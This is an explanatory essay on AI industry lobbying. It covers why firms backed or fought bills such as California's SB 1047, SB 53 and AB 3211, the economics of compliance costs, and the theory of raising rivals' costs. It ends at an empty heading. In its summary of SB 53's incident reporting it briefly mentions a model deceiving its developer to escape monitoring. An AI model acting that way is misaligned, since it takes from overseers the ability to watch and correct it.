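# Why industry embraces some AI rules and resists others

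## The rules, the firms and how positions are recorded

In August 2024 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, supported AB 3211, a California bill that would have required technology companies to label AI-generated content, according to Reuters' *OpenAI supports California AI bill requiring 'watermarking' of synthetic content* (2024). The same month it opposed SB 1047, another California bill, which would have required developers of the most powerful AI models to test them for safety.

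Neither bill became law, but the pattern has continued. Since 2023, lawmakers in the US states, the US Congress, the European Union and the United Kingdom have debated or passed rules on AI, and the companies that would have to obey them have welcomed some and fought others. Possible reasons include the cost of complying, the burden a rule places on competitors, and the industry's influence over the people who write the rules.

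In 2024 OpenAI explained that the two subjects belonged to different levels of government. In a letter to Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, OpenAI (2024) argued that the most advanced models raise questions of national security, which the federal government should handle, and that states could usefully legislate on narrower matters such as hiring bias and deepfakes (realistic faked images, sound or video). This reasoning fits both positions. It is also convenient for a company that dislikes a state bill, since the federal law it says it prefers does not yet exist.

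### Five kinds of rule

| Kind of rule | What it demands | When it bites | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance | AI-generated content must carry information on its origin, readable by machine, by people or both | From release, each time the system produces content | A public agency or attorney general |
| Disclosure | A developer must publish or report its safety practices, incidents or training data | Around release, and soon after an incident | A public agency or attorney general, usually through fines |
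| Testing and audit | A developer must test its models, or let outsiders check the models or its own conduct | Tests before release; audits at intervals | Outside assessors report; the state punishes |
| Thresholds | A coverage threshold fixes who must obey; an action threshold fixes when a developer must add safeguards or withhold a model | Coverage once a model or company crosses the line; action usually before release | The developer measures first; the state can challenge the result |
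| Liability | Whoever is legally responsible for harm must pay for it | After the harm | Courts, when an injured person or an attorney general sues |

A provenance rule can cover companies other than the one that makes the AI system. AB 3211 would have required AI providers to put hidden, hard-to-remove watermarks in their systems' output and would have placed separate duties on large online platforms, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 3211 (Wicks)* (2024). China already has a binding national standard that requires both hidden and visible labels. Alibaba, which is subject to the standard, helped draft it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded comparison of AI companies by a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology.

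American state bills on advanced AI share a focus on disclosure. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds an emerging consensus on publishing and implementing safety frameworks in bills from California, New York, Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a plan for reducing catastrophic risks, requires developers to report certain safety incidents, and protects whistleblowers (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Developers have 15 days to report an incident under SB 53 and 72 hours under New York's RAISE Act, but both laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Reportable incidents include the theft of a model's trained parameters that leads to death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring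 in a way that raises catastrophic risk.

SB 53 sets no minimum standard for the plan. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that a developer could publish a plan admitting that it does almost nothing about these risks and still comply. The developer could also drop a promise by posting a new version of the plan. Amendments had already cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

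The group proposes outside verification, arguing that without it the state will catch only fairly egregious breaches of SB 53. Bills and press reports use the terms for such checks loosely. An audit checks whether a developer complied with the law or its own safety plan, while an independent evaluation assesses how dangerous a model is, regardless of the plan. A developer with a weak plan can therefore pass its audit even if an evaluator finds its model alarming.

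Much of the lobbying concerns where to set coverage thresholds, though a coverage threshold imposes no duties by itself. According to MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, SB 53 applies to models above a certain computing power and keeps its heavier duties for developers with at least $500 million in revenue. Action thresholds are rarer in law. SB 53 leaves each large developer to define its own, and the Future of Life Institute complains that the companies' frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds.

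AI companies can face liability without a new statute, and families have already sued OpenAI and Google over suicides that they link to chatbots. A bill can change who may sue, whom they may sue, and for what. SB 1047 would have exposed developers to lawsuits and civil penalties if they failed to take "reasonable care" against catastrophe, according to Digital Insurance's *OpenAI says California's controversial AI bill will hurt innovation*. Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* notes that a proposed California ballot measure on children and chatbots included a private right of action, which lets individuals sue without waiting for the attorney general.

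One bill can combine several of these rules, so opposition to the bill does not show which rule a company objects to. SB 1047 contained testing duties, thresholds and liability, but OpenAI used most of its letter to make a different objection, that a state should not be writing the rules.

### Who "industry" is

The AI industry includes six groups with different interests. Frontier developers train the most capable general-purpose models; the best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Platforms host what other people post. Open-weight developers let anyone download, run and alter their models, so they cannot supervise later use. Meta had this in mind when it sought exemptions for open-source systems from the EU's AI Act. Deployers use or resell models that others made. Investors hold stakes in many of these companies at once, and trade associations represent members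 from all of these groups. A single company can belong to several groups, as Google does.

SB 53 binds only developers, whereas Colorado's 2024 AI law also covers deployers (MultiState, *California's Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again*, 2025). Deployers therefore have their own spokesmen. In KQED's *AI Regulation Still in the Mix as California Legislature Returns to Session*, Morgan Reed, president of the App Association, which represents makers of smartphone apps, said that AI was as likely to turn up at a local bike store as in Microsoft's products, and that lawmakers had to think about the tiny users too. KQED also reported that prominent venture capitalists professed the same concern for small companies. One of the largest venture firms, Andreessen Horowitz (2024), told Wiener that SB 1047 would hinder innovation and investment.

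AB 3211 shows how far these interests can diverge. Microsoft and Adobe joined OpenAI in backing the bill, according to THE Journal's *California AI Watermarking Bill Supported by OpenAI* (2024). On the day Reuters reported OpenAI's support, four trade associations wrote to oppose the bill. The letter from TechNet (2024), a network of technology executives, focused on platforms, which would have had to label the content their users post, and on camera makers, which would have had to build the technology into every new device. OpenAI at the time ran no large platform and made no cameras, while Google owns YouTube and sells phones. TechNet also argued for federal standards, as OpenAI had done five days earlier in opposing the other bill.

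### Where companies state their positions

Registered positions are the most formal source. Before a California committee hears a bill, committee staff write an analysis that names its supporters and opponents. For AB 3211, the summary by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed four civic groups in support, four business associations against, and no frontier developer on either side. It does not include OpenAI's support, which became public only in August, after amendments, because each analysis covers only one hearing and one version of the text.

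Testimony adds little. At a hearing in April 2023, the same committee allowed each side two witnesses for three minutes each, and additional supporters could give only their name, affiliation and position, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2023). Letters give reasons, so they are the best source on why a company took its side. But they are also advocacy, and associations write many of them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), for example, urged Newsom to veto SB 1047, arguing that it was premature and duplicated federal work.

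Leaked or officially released documents sometimes show what a company asked for in private. TIME reported in 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials to spare foundation models such as GPT-4 from strict obligations unless somebody adapted them for specific uses. Few such documents become public, and they give no information about companies whose documents stayed private.

Spending on lobbying and elections provides a broader record. Lobbyists in Washington received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, with Microsoft, Meta and Google spending the most, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than $3.5 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026, compared with $3.1 million in all of 2025. Leading the Future, a political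 fund that OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman set up with Andreessen Horowitz, has raised more than $125 million since mid-2025. It campaigns against "burdensome regulation", in which it includes pre-release safety testing and liability. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI guardrails.

### How the record misleads

An association can oppose a bill that its own member supports. TechNet, which had earlier welcomed Anthropic as a member, opposed SB 53, while Anthropic endorsed it. TechNet also announced OpenAI's membership, and the order of its notices suggests that both companies had joined before July 2024, so OpenAI was probably a member when TechNet wrote against AB 3211. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed Illinois's SB 315, a safety bill for frontier developers, while the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it. Google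 and Meta belong to that association, but nothing public shows whether they asked for the opposition or merely didn't prevent it.

Registered labels can also be misleading. On SB 1047, Google registered "oppose unless amended", Meta registered "concerns", and Anthropic at one stage registered "support if amended". Anthropic's label meant that it did not support the current bill, and it amounts to opposition if lawmakers refuse the changes, even though it sounds the friendliest of the three. Meta lobbied against the bill despite registering only "concerns".

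Executives' political spending is similarly hard to interpret. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, has said that the company does not directly fund any super PAC (an American committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections). In the same year that OpenAI endorsed a state safety bill, the fund of its co-founder, Brockman, campaigned against mandatory testing. Whether OpenAI contradicted itself depends on whether Brockman's spending represents the company's position.

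Most lobbying leaves no usable record of the positions taken. American law requires lobbyists to report their clients, fees and topics, and Hillier tried to work out AI positions from those reports in *Feeling the Elephant*. One report showed that Microsoft had paid a Washington firm $60,000 in the last quarter of 2024 for work on issues that included AI, cloud computing, supply chains and privacy. Hillier could not tell which topics mattered most or which congressional staff the lobbyists had met. The listed topics also don't show which side a company took. Anthropic's filings list "AI safety standards", which could mean lobbying for or against them.

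### Two attempts to compile the positions

Two attempts to compile this material appeared in late 2025. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices on his website AI Lab Watch, published one in September. The Future of Life Institute published the other in the Winter 2025 edition of its safety index. They cover mostly the same companies and laws but disagree.

| Case | Stein-Perlman | The institute |
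|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on SB 53 | Opposes | No public stance |
| Meta on SB 53 | Called it a step in the right direction after it passed the legislature | No public stance |
| Anthropic on the final SB 1047 | Neutral | Cautious support from its chief executive |
| Anthropic on the RAISE Act | Policy chief critical | No entry |

Stein-Perlman classifies documents by what he thinks they amount to. He counts OpenAI's letter to Newsom, which urged California to align with federal and global guidelines rather than add its own requirements, as opposition to SB 53. The institute files it under the displacement of state laws by federal ones. Stein-Perlman's reading seems better, since California was then proposing to add its own requirements, though such a letter is still weaker than a registered "oppose". On SB 1047, the two compilers interpret the same Anthropic letter, which said that the bill's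 benefits probably outweighed its costs but that the company was not certain. Stein-Perlman argues that readers have taken the letter as more supportive than it was, because someone who finds a bill barely better than nothing may reasonably prefer to wait for a better one.

The institute's written definition of evidence includes public statements, consultation responses, testimony and membership of associations that lobby. It applies the membership criterion unevenly. It records TechNet's opposition to SB 53 under Google, but records no stance for OpenAI, which also belonged to TechNet. Leaving TechNet's view out of Anthropic's entry makes sense because Anthropic had publicly disagreed with the association, but OpenAI had not done so.

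The institute's grades don't measure lobbying either. In the 2026 edition, a panel of experts gives each company a single mark, from A to F, for a whole domain. Policy engagement is one of ten indicators in that domain, and each expert decides how much weight to give it. Anthropic's B+ and Meta's D+ also reflect matters such as whether the company publishes the standing instructions it gives its models. The description of an A includes advocacy for stronger safety and accountability standards, so supporting such standards counts in a company's favor.

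Both compilers want tighter rules on dangerous AI, and both looked mainly at such laws. The institute's entries for OpenAI omit the company's support for AB 3211. Stein-Perlman left out state bills that he thought irrelevant to AI safety, and wrote that he assumed the companies opposed them.

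## What compliance costs, and who can afford it

Some companies in the record may have based their positions simply on what a bill would cost them. But an AI rule can impose four kinds of cost, which affect large and small companies differently.

A fixed compliance cost is about the same for a firm with fifty employees as for one with fifty thousand, because both need lawyers to read the statute, someone to write the safety plan, and a team to keep the records. A cost per unit of output grows with the business. If a law requires an assessment of each AI product, a firm with ten products pays for ten assessments. Delay costs a company the sales it would have made while a finished model waits for a test result or an approval. Open-ended exposure is the risk of a penalty or a damages award whose size nobody can state in advance.

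As a share of yearly revenue, the total is

(F + cQ + Dm + E) / R

where F is the yearly fixed cost, c the cost per unit, Q the number of units, D the days of delay in a year, m the income lost on each of those days, E the yearly loss the company expects from penalties and lawsuits, and R its revenue. As a firm grows, F stays put while R rises, so F/R shrinks. Q and m tend to rise along with R, so unit costs and delay take roughly the same share from a large firm as from a small one. E is harder to pin down. A cap on penalties makes it behave almost like a fixed cost, but without a cap the firm with the deepest pockets has the most to lose.

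### A worked example

Suppose a law requires a safety program that costs $5 million a year. That is 0.025% of revenue for a firm that takes in $20 billion a year, but 10% for a firm that takes in $50 million, which could easily be the smaller firm's whole profit.

The large firm probably runs much of the program already. If it does 80% of the work voluntarily, the law adds only $1 million to its costs, or 0.005% of revenue. In general, the added fixed cost as a share of revenue is (1 − a)F / R, where a is the share of the required work that the firm would do anyway. If the small firm would do none of it, its added cost stays at 10% of revenue. That share is 2,000 times the large firm's, up from 400 times before counting voluntary work.

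A delay, by contrast, would cost both firms the same share of their revenue. Suppose the law also holds back a new model for 90 days, and the model would have raised revenue by 10%. The large firm would lose about $490 million in sales and the small firm about $1.2 million, each about 2.5% of yearly revenue. The large firm's loss is nearly 500 times what the safety program adds to its costs. Some customers would wait and buy later, so the true loss may be smaller, but it would have to be several hundred times smaller before the safety program mattered as much to the large firm.

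A large developer can therefore easily accept a law that requires what it already does. Under California's SB 53, every frontier developer has to publish a report with each new model. According to ZwillGen, an American law firm, the report includes the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses. Any company that sells a model already has this information. Some developers had also published safety plans before any law required them, and for these companies SB 53 mainly made existing documents binding.

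Complying with one law can also reduce the work of complying with the next. Freshfields, another law firm, notes that California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act overlap on transparency, governance and incident reporting. The EU has a code of practice that explains how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the Act, and METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has compared the code's safety chapter with SB 53. A company that has already built a safety program to meet the EU's requirements has less to do to meet California's.

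Writing a practice into law takes away a company's freedom to drop it to save money in a bad year. SB 53 leaves much of that freedom in place because developers may revise their own plans, which makes the law unusually easy for them to accept.

A low compliance cost explains why a company would not bother to fight a bill, but not why it would campaign for it, since even $1 million is still an expense. A company that actively supports a bill must expect some gain, such as a heavier burden on its competitors, or think the rule is a good one.

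### What happened after Europe's privacy law

AI laws are too new for us to know which firms will survive them, so the best evidence on who can afford digital regulation comes from privacy law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on May 25, 2018. It applies to firms anywhere in the world that handle the personal data of people in the EU, and fines can reach 4% of a firm's global revenue. Firms have to audit how they use data, secure it, and respond when users ask to see their data or have it deleted.

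Economists had already predicted that rules of this type would favor large firms. In *Privacy Regulation and Market Structure*, Campbell, Goldfarb and Tucker (2015) mathematically modeled a rule requiring users' consent and found that it gives an advantage to firms with a wide range of services. Consent is a nuisance for users, but they can agree once to a company's search, email and maps, while a specialist puts them to the same trouble for a single service. The rule hurts every firm, but small and new firms most. The effect is worst where services are free, as on the advertising-funded internet, because the specialist cannot cut its price to compensate.

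Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the vendors that supply websites with advertising, hosting, audience measurement and social media features. Throughout 2018 they visited more than 27,000 leading sites, using a connection that made them appear to be in France, and recorded which vendors each site contacted. In the week after GDPR enforcement began, sites' use of vendors fell by 15%, and three quarters of the drop came within two days of the deadline. Sites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%, mainly because Google and Facebook gained share.

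This supports Campbell and colleagues' conclusion but not their mechanism. The rise in concentration did not depend on whether a site asked its visitors for consent, so the sites drove it rather than the visitors. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a site may prefer a large vendor for its better product or for its better compliance, which lowers the site's legal risk. A business choosing whose AI model to build on could reason the same way.

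The effect also faded by the end of 2018, when vendor use and concentration were back at their earlier levels, except in advertising, where concentration had jumped by 25.3% and was still 6.3% higher. Johnson and colleagues trust their short-run figures more than the later ones, because vendor use had been growing for years and they had no clean control group to show how much it would have grown without the law. Regulators also fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020, so part of the rebound may reflect sites learning that they could get away with more. The Marketing Science Institute and a privacy program at George Mason University funded the study.

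Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied much smaller businesses, using data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. In their model, a developer launches an app before the GDPR if its expected revenue, r, exceeds its development cost, C₀. The law raises that cost to C₁ and, by making it harder to sell advertising based on personal data, cuts revenue by Δ, so a new app is worth launching only if r − Δ > C₁. The developer of an existing app has already paid to develop it, and keeps it only if what it still earns exceeds C₁ − C₀, the cost of bringing it into compliance. Weak apps should therefore leave when the law takes effect, and fewer new ones should arrive.

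About a third of the available apps disappeared, and the entry of new apps fell by 47.2%. The number of apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year of launch fell nearly as much as the number of launches, so some of the missing apps would have been popular. Janßen and colleagues estimate that in the long run the law reduces consumer surplus, the value users get beyond what they pay, by 32%.

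A reply from the University of Oxford (2022) objects that the study has no control condition and probably overestimates the exits. Janßen and colleagues, some of whom had funding from the German state of Baden-Württemberg, concede that apps outside the GDPR's reach, which could serve as controls, are hard to find. The one-third figure is therefore doubtful. It is more certain that the GDPR drove out some apps, because the team also surveyed 650 German app developers in October 2019. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided against launching an app it had already developed. The survey did not cover developers who had gone out of business.

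### Why mid-sized firms can bear the most

*The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) finds that the smallest firms do not always carry the heaviest burden, which they would if compliance were only a fixed cost. The study rated 19,636 job tasks from a database of American occupations by how much each involves complying with regulation. It combined the ratings with a government survey of about 1.2 million workplaces from 2002 to 2014 to estimate the share of each firm's wage bill that pays for compliance. The average is 1.34% on the most conservative definition and 3.33% on one that includes tax work.

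The share of the wage bill that firms spend on compliance rises with size up to about 500 employees and then falls. Mid-sized firms spend a share about 47% higher than the smallest firms do and 18% higher than the largest. Trebbi and colleagues link the decline among large firms to fixed costs, since a large firm can hand the work to a few specialists. They attribute the rise among smaller firms partly to the exemptions that lawmakers often write for small businesses. They found no evidence that gentler enforcement contributes.

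The GDPR findings fit this curve, because the GDPR applies to a lone app developer as well as to Google. But the curve probably understates the burden on small firms. It covers only existing firms, so it misses startups that never opened because of a rule. It also omits spending on outside lawyers and accountants, whom small firms probably use more, although industry surveys put outside advice at only 2.8% of compliance costs in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing.

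Lawmakers have built similar exemptions into AI rules. SB 53 exempts developers that have not trained a model with 10²⁶ or more computing operations, and its heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. For a developer just over that revenue line, the $5 million program in the worked example would cost 1% of revenue, 40 times the $20 billion firm's share. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the AI Act's relief for small firms to companies with fewer than 750 employees and up to €150 million in turnover, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Proposal to amend the AI Act (Digital Omnibus on AI)*. Eunews (2025) reported an expected saving of at least €225 million a year.

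An argument that a bill will crush startups should be checked against the bill's coverage threshold. The companies with the strongest complaint about cost may be those slightly above that threshold.

### Estimates for AI rules

Published estimates of what AI rules cost are forecasts, and many come from people with a stake in the debate. The best-known estimate comes from a study of the planned AI Act that the European Commission paid for. In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) assumed an average AI system that cost €170,000 to develop. They estimated the minutes each required task would take, priced the time at €32 an hour, and added purchases and extra staff. The total was €29,277 a year, or 17% of the development cost. The largest item was making the system robust and accurate, at €10,733.

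Allowing for the work that firms would do anyway and for learning over time cut the estimate for 2025 by about 36%, to €18,629, or 11% of the development cost. Setting up a quality management system, the internal procedures that document how a firm meets the rules, would cost another €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain. A firm whose only product cost €170,000 would spend more on the system than on the product. A firm with fifty products would spend at most €6,600 per product to set it up.

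The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, used this work to forecast that the Act would cost European business €31 billion over five years. CEPS, the Brussels think tank that had led the study, objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the forecast applied the 17% to all AI spending, when the study assumed that only about 10% of systems would fall under the main requirements. CEPS added that 17% was the cost for a company that wasn't already doing any of the required work.

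The two sides also disagreed about whether to count the cost of a new quality management system. Ben Mueller, who wrote the Center's paper, included it. Commission staff replied that most companies making AI already had such a system, so counting it would mislead, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021). The disagreement is about how much of the required work firms already do. The Commission's assumption is reasonable for an established maker of medical devices but wrong for a new company.

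The study left out outside legal advice and consultants' fees. The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* adds that an estimate of compliance cost alone misses the disproportionate effect on small firms, costs passed on to consumers, and market uncertainty. Few of these qualifications appear where the number is cited. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) still cites 17% as an upper estimate and €400,000 as the cost for some systems. CEPS had traced the €400,000 figure to the Center's adding together the set-up and maintenance costs of a quality management system.

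For developers of general-purpose models, the nearest equivalent is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). The Future Society, a nonprofit that wanted stricter rules, estimated the cost of meeting the European Parliament's draft requirements, the heaviest then under negotiation. It assumed San Francisco salaries and a failed first outside evaluation, and counted only work beyond what developers already did.

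| Computing power used in training | Investment in the model | Internal evaluation | Outside evaluation | Documents and quality system | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | €61 million | €363,000 | €101,000 | €360,000 | 1.34% |
| 10²⁵ operations | €234 million | €483,000 | €138,000 | €360,000 | 0.42% |
| 10²⁶ operations | €1,993 million | €644,000 | €410,000 | €360,000 | 0.07% |

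The largest model costs about 33 times as much to build as the smallest, but its compliance bill is only 1.7 times as high. Because compliance costs are nearly fixed, they fall steeply as a share of investment as models get larger. The Future Society concluded that lawmakers could safely demand more. But its calculation leaves out delay and legal exposure, and it measures cost against investment in the model, which makes compliance look more affordable than it is for a developer that has raised a lot of money and earned little.

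Companies themselves worried about those omissions. *Sandboxing the AI Act* (2023) describes a trial run of the Act by DIGITALEUROPE, a European trade association. Participants could not yet determine the cost of compliance, but many expected the work to take more than 12 months after the technical standards were final. They also raised liability as a problem.

American estimates are smaller and no more reliable. Under President Biden, the Commerce Department proposed that companies with the most advanced models or computing clusters report to it every quarter. The department expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies and estimated that they would spend 5,000 hours a year on it in total. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Rinehart (2025) puts this at 333 hours per company. At $100.61 an hour,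 the wage that a California study assumed for lawyers, each company would pay about $33,500 a year.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association all told the department that it had badly underestimated the burden. But a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend less than 0.002% of it on reporting even if the cost were ten times the department's estimate. Such a company is therefore more likely to object to the reporting itself, or to what the government might do with the reports, than to the expense of filling in the forms.

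Rinehart distrusts official estimates and asked three chatbots to play compliance officers instead. Their first-year estimates for the reporting rule ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours, a spread that reflects the method more than the rule. Official estimates have a poor record too. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found one paperwork estimate too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

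Rules on the use of AI reach many more firms, including small ones. A study commissioned by California estimated that the state's privacy rules on automated decisions, such as those about loans and jobs, would cost each business $21,874 to $32,810 in the first year. For AB 1018, a California bill on the same subject, Rinehart (2025), in *The hidden price tag of California's AI oversight bill*, again used chatbots to estimate the cost, at $2 million to $6 million per firm over a decade. That is $200,000 to $600,000 a year, which would be negligible for a frontier developer, 0.4% to 1.2% of revenue for a firm with $50 million in revenue, and ruinous for a small shop.

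Estimates of the cost of complying with SB 53 are hard to find. A single penalty can be at most $1 million, which is 0.005% of the revenue of a firm that takes in $20 billion, and only the state attorney general can seek one.

Besides paying for an outside audit, a company may have to give the auditors access to non-public information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of audit. At the higher levels, auditors rely less on the company's own statements and see more of this information, which can include model internals, training processes and interviews with staff. Companies may object to this access more than to the fee. Brundage's organization, AVERI, advocates such audits, but the paper describes the two highest levels as not yet feasible, so any price for them would be a guess.

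If cost drives companies' positions, large developers should accept rules whose cost is small and known in advance, such as labels, published safety plans and incident reports with capped penalties. They should resist rules that can hold back a release or expose them to unlimited payments. Small firms and their associations should also object to fixed costs until a coverage threshold exempts them. The prediction fails if a large developer spends heavily to defeat a cheap rule with capped penalties, or backs a rule that lets a regulator block its models or leaves its liability uncapped.

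## Rules that raise rivals' costs

A company can profit from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983), a working paper for the Federal Trade Commission, made this case. The argument would explain why a company campaigns for a rule, which a low compliance cost cannot explain.

Salop and Scheffman studied how a dominant firm can hurt its competitors. The textbook method is predatory pricing, in which the firm sells at a loss until a rival gives up. The large firm loses money faster than its victim and earns it back only later, if at all. Raising the rival's costs avoids these losses. A competitor with higher costs cuts its output quickly, so the dominant firm can raise its price or take more of the market right away, even if no rival goes out of business. Their examples include a boycott that may have cut a shop off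 from its best suppliers, an industry-wide wage contract that hit labor-intensive firms hardest, and government regulation. They noted that a compulsory product standard can shut out rivals at almost no cost to the dominant firm.

### The steps of the argument

A legal rule can increase a dominant firm's profit by adding more to its rivals' cost of supplying one more unit than to the firm's own. The rivals then supply less, and the price goes up. If the price rises by more than the rule adds to the dominant firm's average cost, the firm earns a wider margin on every unit, so its profit rises even if it sells no more than before.

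Any of these steps can fail. The rule may burden all firms alike, or the price may rise by less than the dominant firm's own costs. If customers would leave at the slightest increase, the price may not rise at all, and then, in Salop and Scheffman's analysis, the dominant firm gains nothing from the price.

They also worked out how lopsided the burden has to be. Their market has one dominant firm and many small competitors that take the price as given. Without changing its output, the dominant firm gains if

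ΔMC / ΔAC > 1 + ε / [(1 − σ) × εₛ]

where ΔMC is the increase in the small firms' marginal cost (the cost of one more unit), ΔAC is the increase in the dominant firm's average cost, and σ is the dominant firm's share of the market. The elasticity of demand, ε, is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%, and εₛ is the percentage by which the small firms' supply grows. If the dominant firm has 60% of the market, ε is 1 and εₛ is 2, the small firms' costs must rise by more than 2.25 times as much as its own.

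### A worked example with two firms

The same logic holds for two equal firms. Suppose that A and B sell an identical product at a price of P = 100 − Q, where Q is the total they sell, and that each unit costs either firm 40. Each chooses how much to sell, given what the other sells. A's profit is (100 − q_A − q_B − c_A) × q_A, which is highest when q_A = (100 − c_A − q_B) / 2. The same reasoning holds for B, and solving the two equations together gives

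q_A = (100 − 2c_A + c_B) / 3

P = (100 + c_A + c_B) / 3

A's profit equals the square of the quantity it sells. With no rule, each firm sells 20 units at a price of 60 and earns 400.

| Rule | A's unit cost | B's unit cost | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 40 | 60 | 400 | 400 |
| Adds 2 to A, 10 to B | 42 | 50 | 64 | 484 | 196 |
| Adds 5 to both | 45 | 45 | 63.33 | 336 | 336 |
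| Adds 5 to A, exempts B | 45 | 40 | 61.67 | 278 | 469 |

When the rule adds 2 to A's unit cost and 10 to B's, the price rises by 4, twice A's added cost. When it adds 5 to both, the price rises by only 3.33 and both firms lose.

More generally, suppose the rule adds a to A's unit cost and b to B's. A then sells 20 + (b − 2a) / 3 units, and its profit is the square of that number. A therefore gains only if B's added cost is more than twice its own (b > 2a). The price rises by (a + b) / 3, which is more than a under the same condition.

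In the lopsided case, A gains 84 and B loses 204, so together the two firms lose 120, and customers also pay more. A would lobby for this rule and B would fight it. A trade association with both as members would probably oppose it or stay silent, which may be one reason associations and their members take different positions.

A rule can also raise a firm's profits without hurting its rivals. Salop and Scheffman point out that raising every firm's costs equally can increase the whole industry's profits if newcomers cannot easily enter, demand is not very sensitive to price, and marginal costs rise by more than average costs. A rule may also increase demand, for instance by making buyers trust the product, in which case customers can be better off even at a higher price. An AI company that believes safety rules will bring in cautious corporate customers has a commercial reason to support those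 rules that doesn't involve harming anyone.

### A flat fee and a small competitor

Many AI rules impose mainly fixed costs. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the traditional theory dealt with variable costs, which grow with output. A fixed cost is not in the formulas for quantity and price above, so it changes neither unless it makes a firm leave the market.

Suppose a small third firm, with a unit cost of 50, joins the example. Before any rule, the price is 57.5, the two large firms earn 306.25 each and the small one earns 56.25. The government then charges every firm a flat fee of 60. The small firm would lose 3.75 by staying, so it leaves. The price goes back up to 60, and each large firm earns 400 − 60 = 340, which is 33.75 more than before the fee.

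The large firms gain from the fee only if it is between 56.25 and 93.75. Below that range, the small firm stays and the large firms pay the fee without gaining anything. Above it, the small firm leaves, but the large firms lose more in fees than they gain from its departure. If the government exempts the small firm, the small firm keeps its profit of 56.25 and each large firm is left with 246.25.

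Startups don't always quit when they lose money, since investors may fund years of losses in the hope of growth. A fee might therefore have to be much larger than a startup's current profit to drive it out of the market.

### Toys and tobacco

In 2007 Mattel, the largest American toy maker, recalled millions of toys, some of them because of lead paint. That September the toy makers' trade association asked the federal government to make safety testing compulsory. The Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008 required makers of children's products to have their products tested by approved outside laboratories. It also let a company use its own laboratory if the regulator judged the laboratory independent enough, and in 2009 the regulator approved several of Mattel's.

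The burden was heavier for small makers. Mattel could spread the cost of a test over a huge production run and do much of the work in laboratories it already had. Someone who carved wooden toys in small batches had to pay an outside laboratory to test each product. Small toy makers and shops formed the Handmade Toy Alliance to protest, and in 2011 Congress relaxed some testing duties for makers with up to $1 million in revenue.

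It is much less clear that Mattel wanted the law in order to raise its rivals' costs. After the recalls it needed to win back parents, and a compulsory test could do that for the whole industry. It is also unclear that removing handmade toys would raise the price of mass-produced ones, since few parents choose between the two on price. The toy law fits the theory on costs but gives it little support on prices or motive.

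Philip Morris, which sold about half of American cigarettes, backed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009, which put tobacco under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Its main competitors, R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard, opposed the law, and critics called it the Marlboro Monopoly Act, after Philip Morris's leading brand. The law restricted advertising and required FDA review of products introduced after February 2007, both of which make it harder for a smaller brand to win over Marlboro smokers. Reynolds and Lorillard sued over the marketing limits, but Philip Morris did not join them.

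Cigarettes also suit the theory because smokers keep buying when the price goes up. With the numbers from the earlier example but a demand elasticity of 0.4, a common estimate for cigarettes, rivals' costs would have to rise only 1.5 times as much as the dominant firm's, instead of 2.25 times.

Still, advertising limits are an unusual way to raise rivals' costs because they also save rivals money. The law divided the FDA's fees among companies by market share, so Philip Morris paid the most. It benefited because the law made it harder for rivals to reduce its lead in the market. Patricia McDaniel and Ruth Malone read the company's internal documents and concluded in 2005 that it also wanted regulation to repair its public image and improve its position in lawsuits. Philip Morris faced thousands of injury claims, so it could have wanted these benefits even without competitors.

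### Licenses and exemptions in AI

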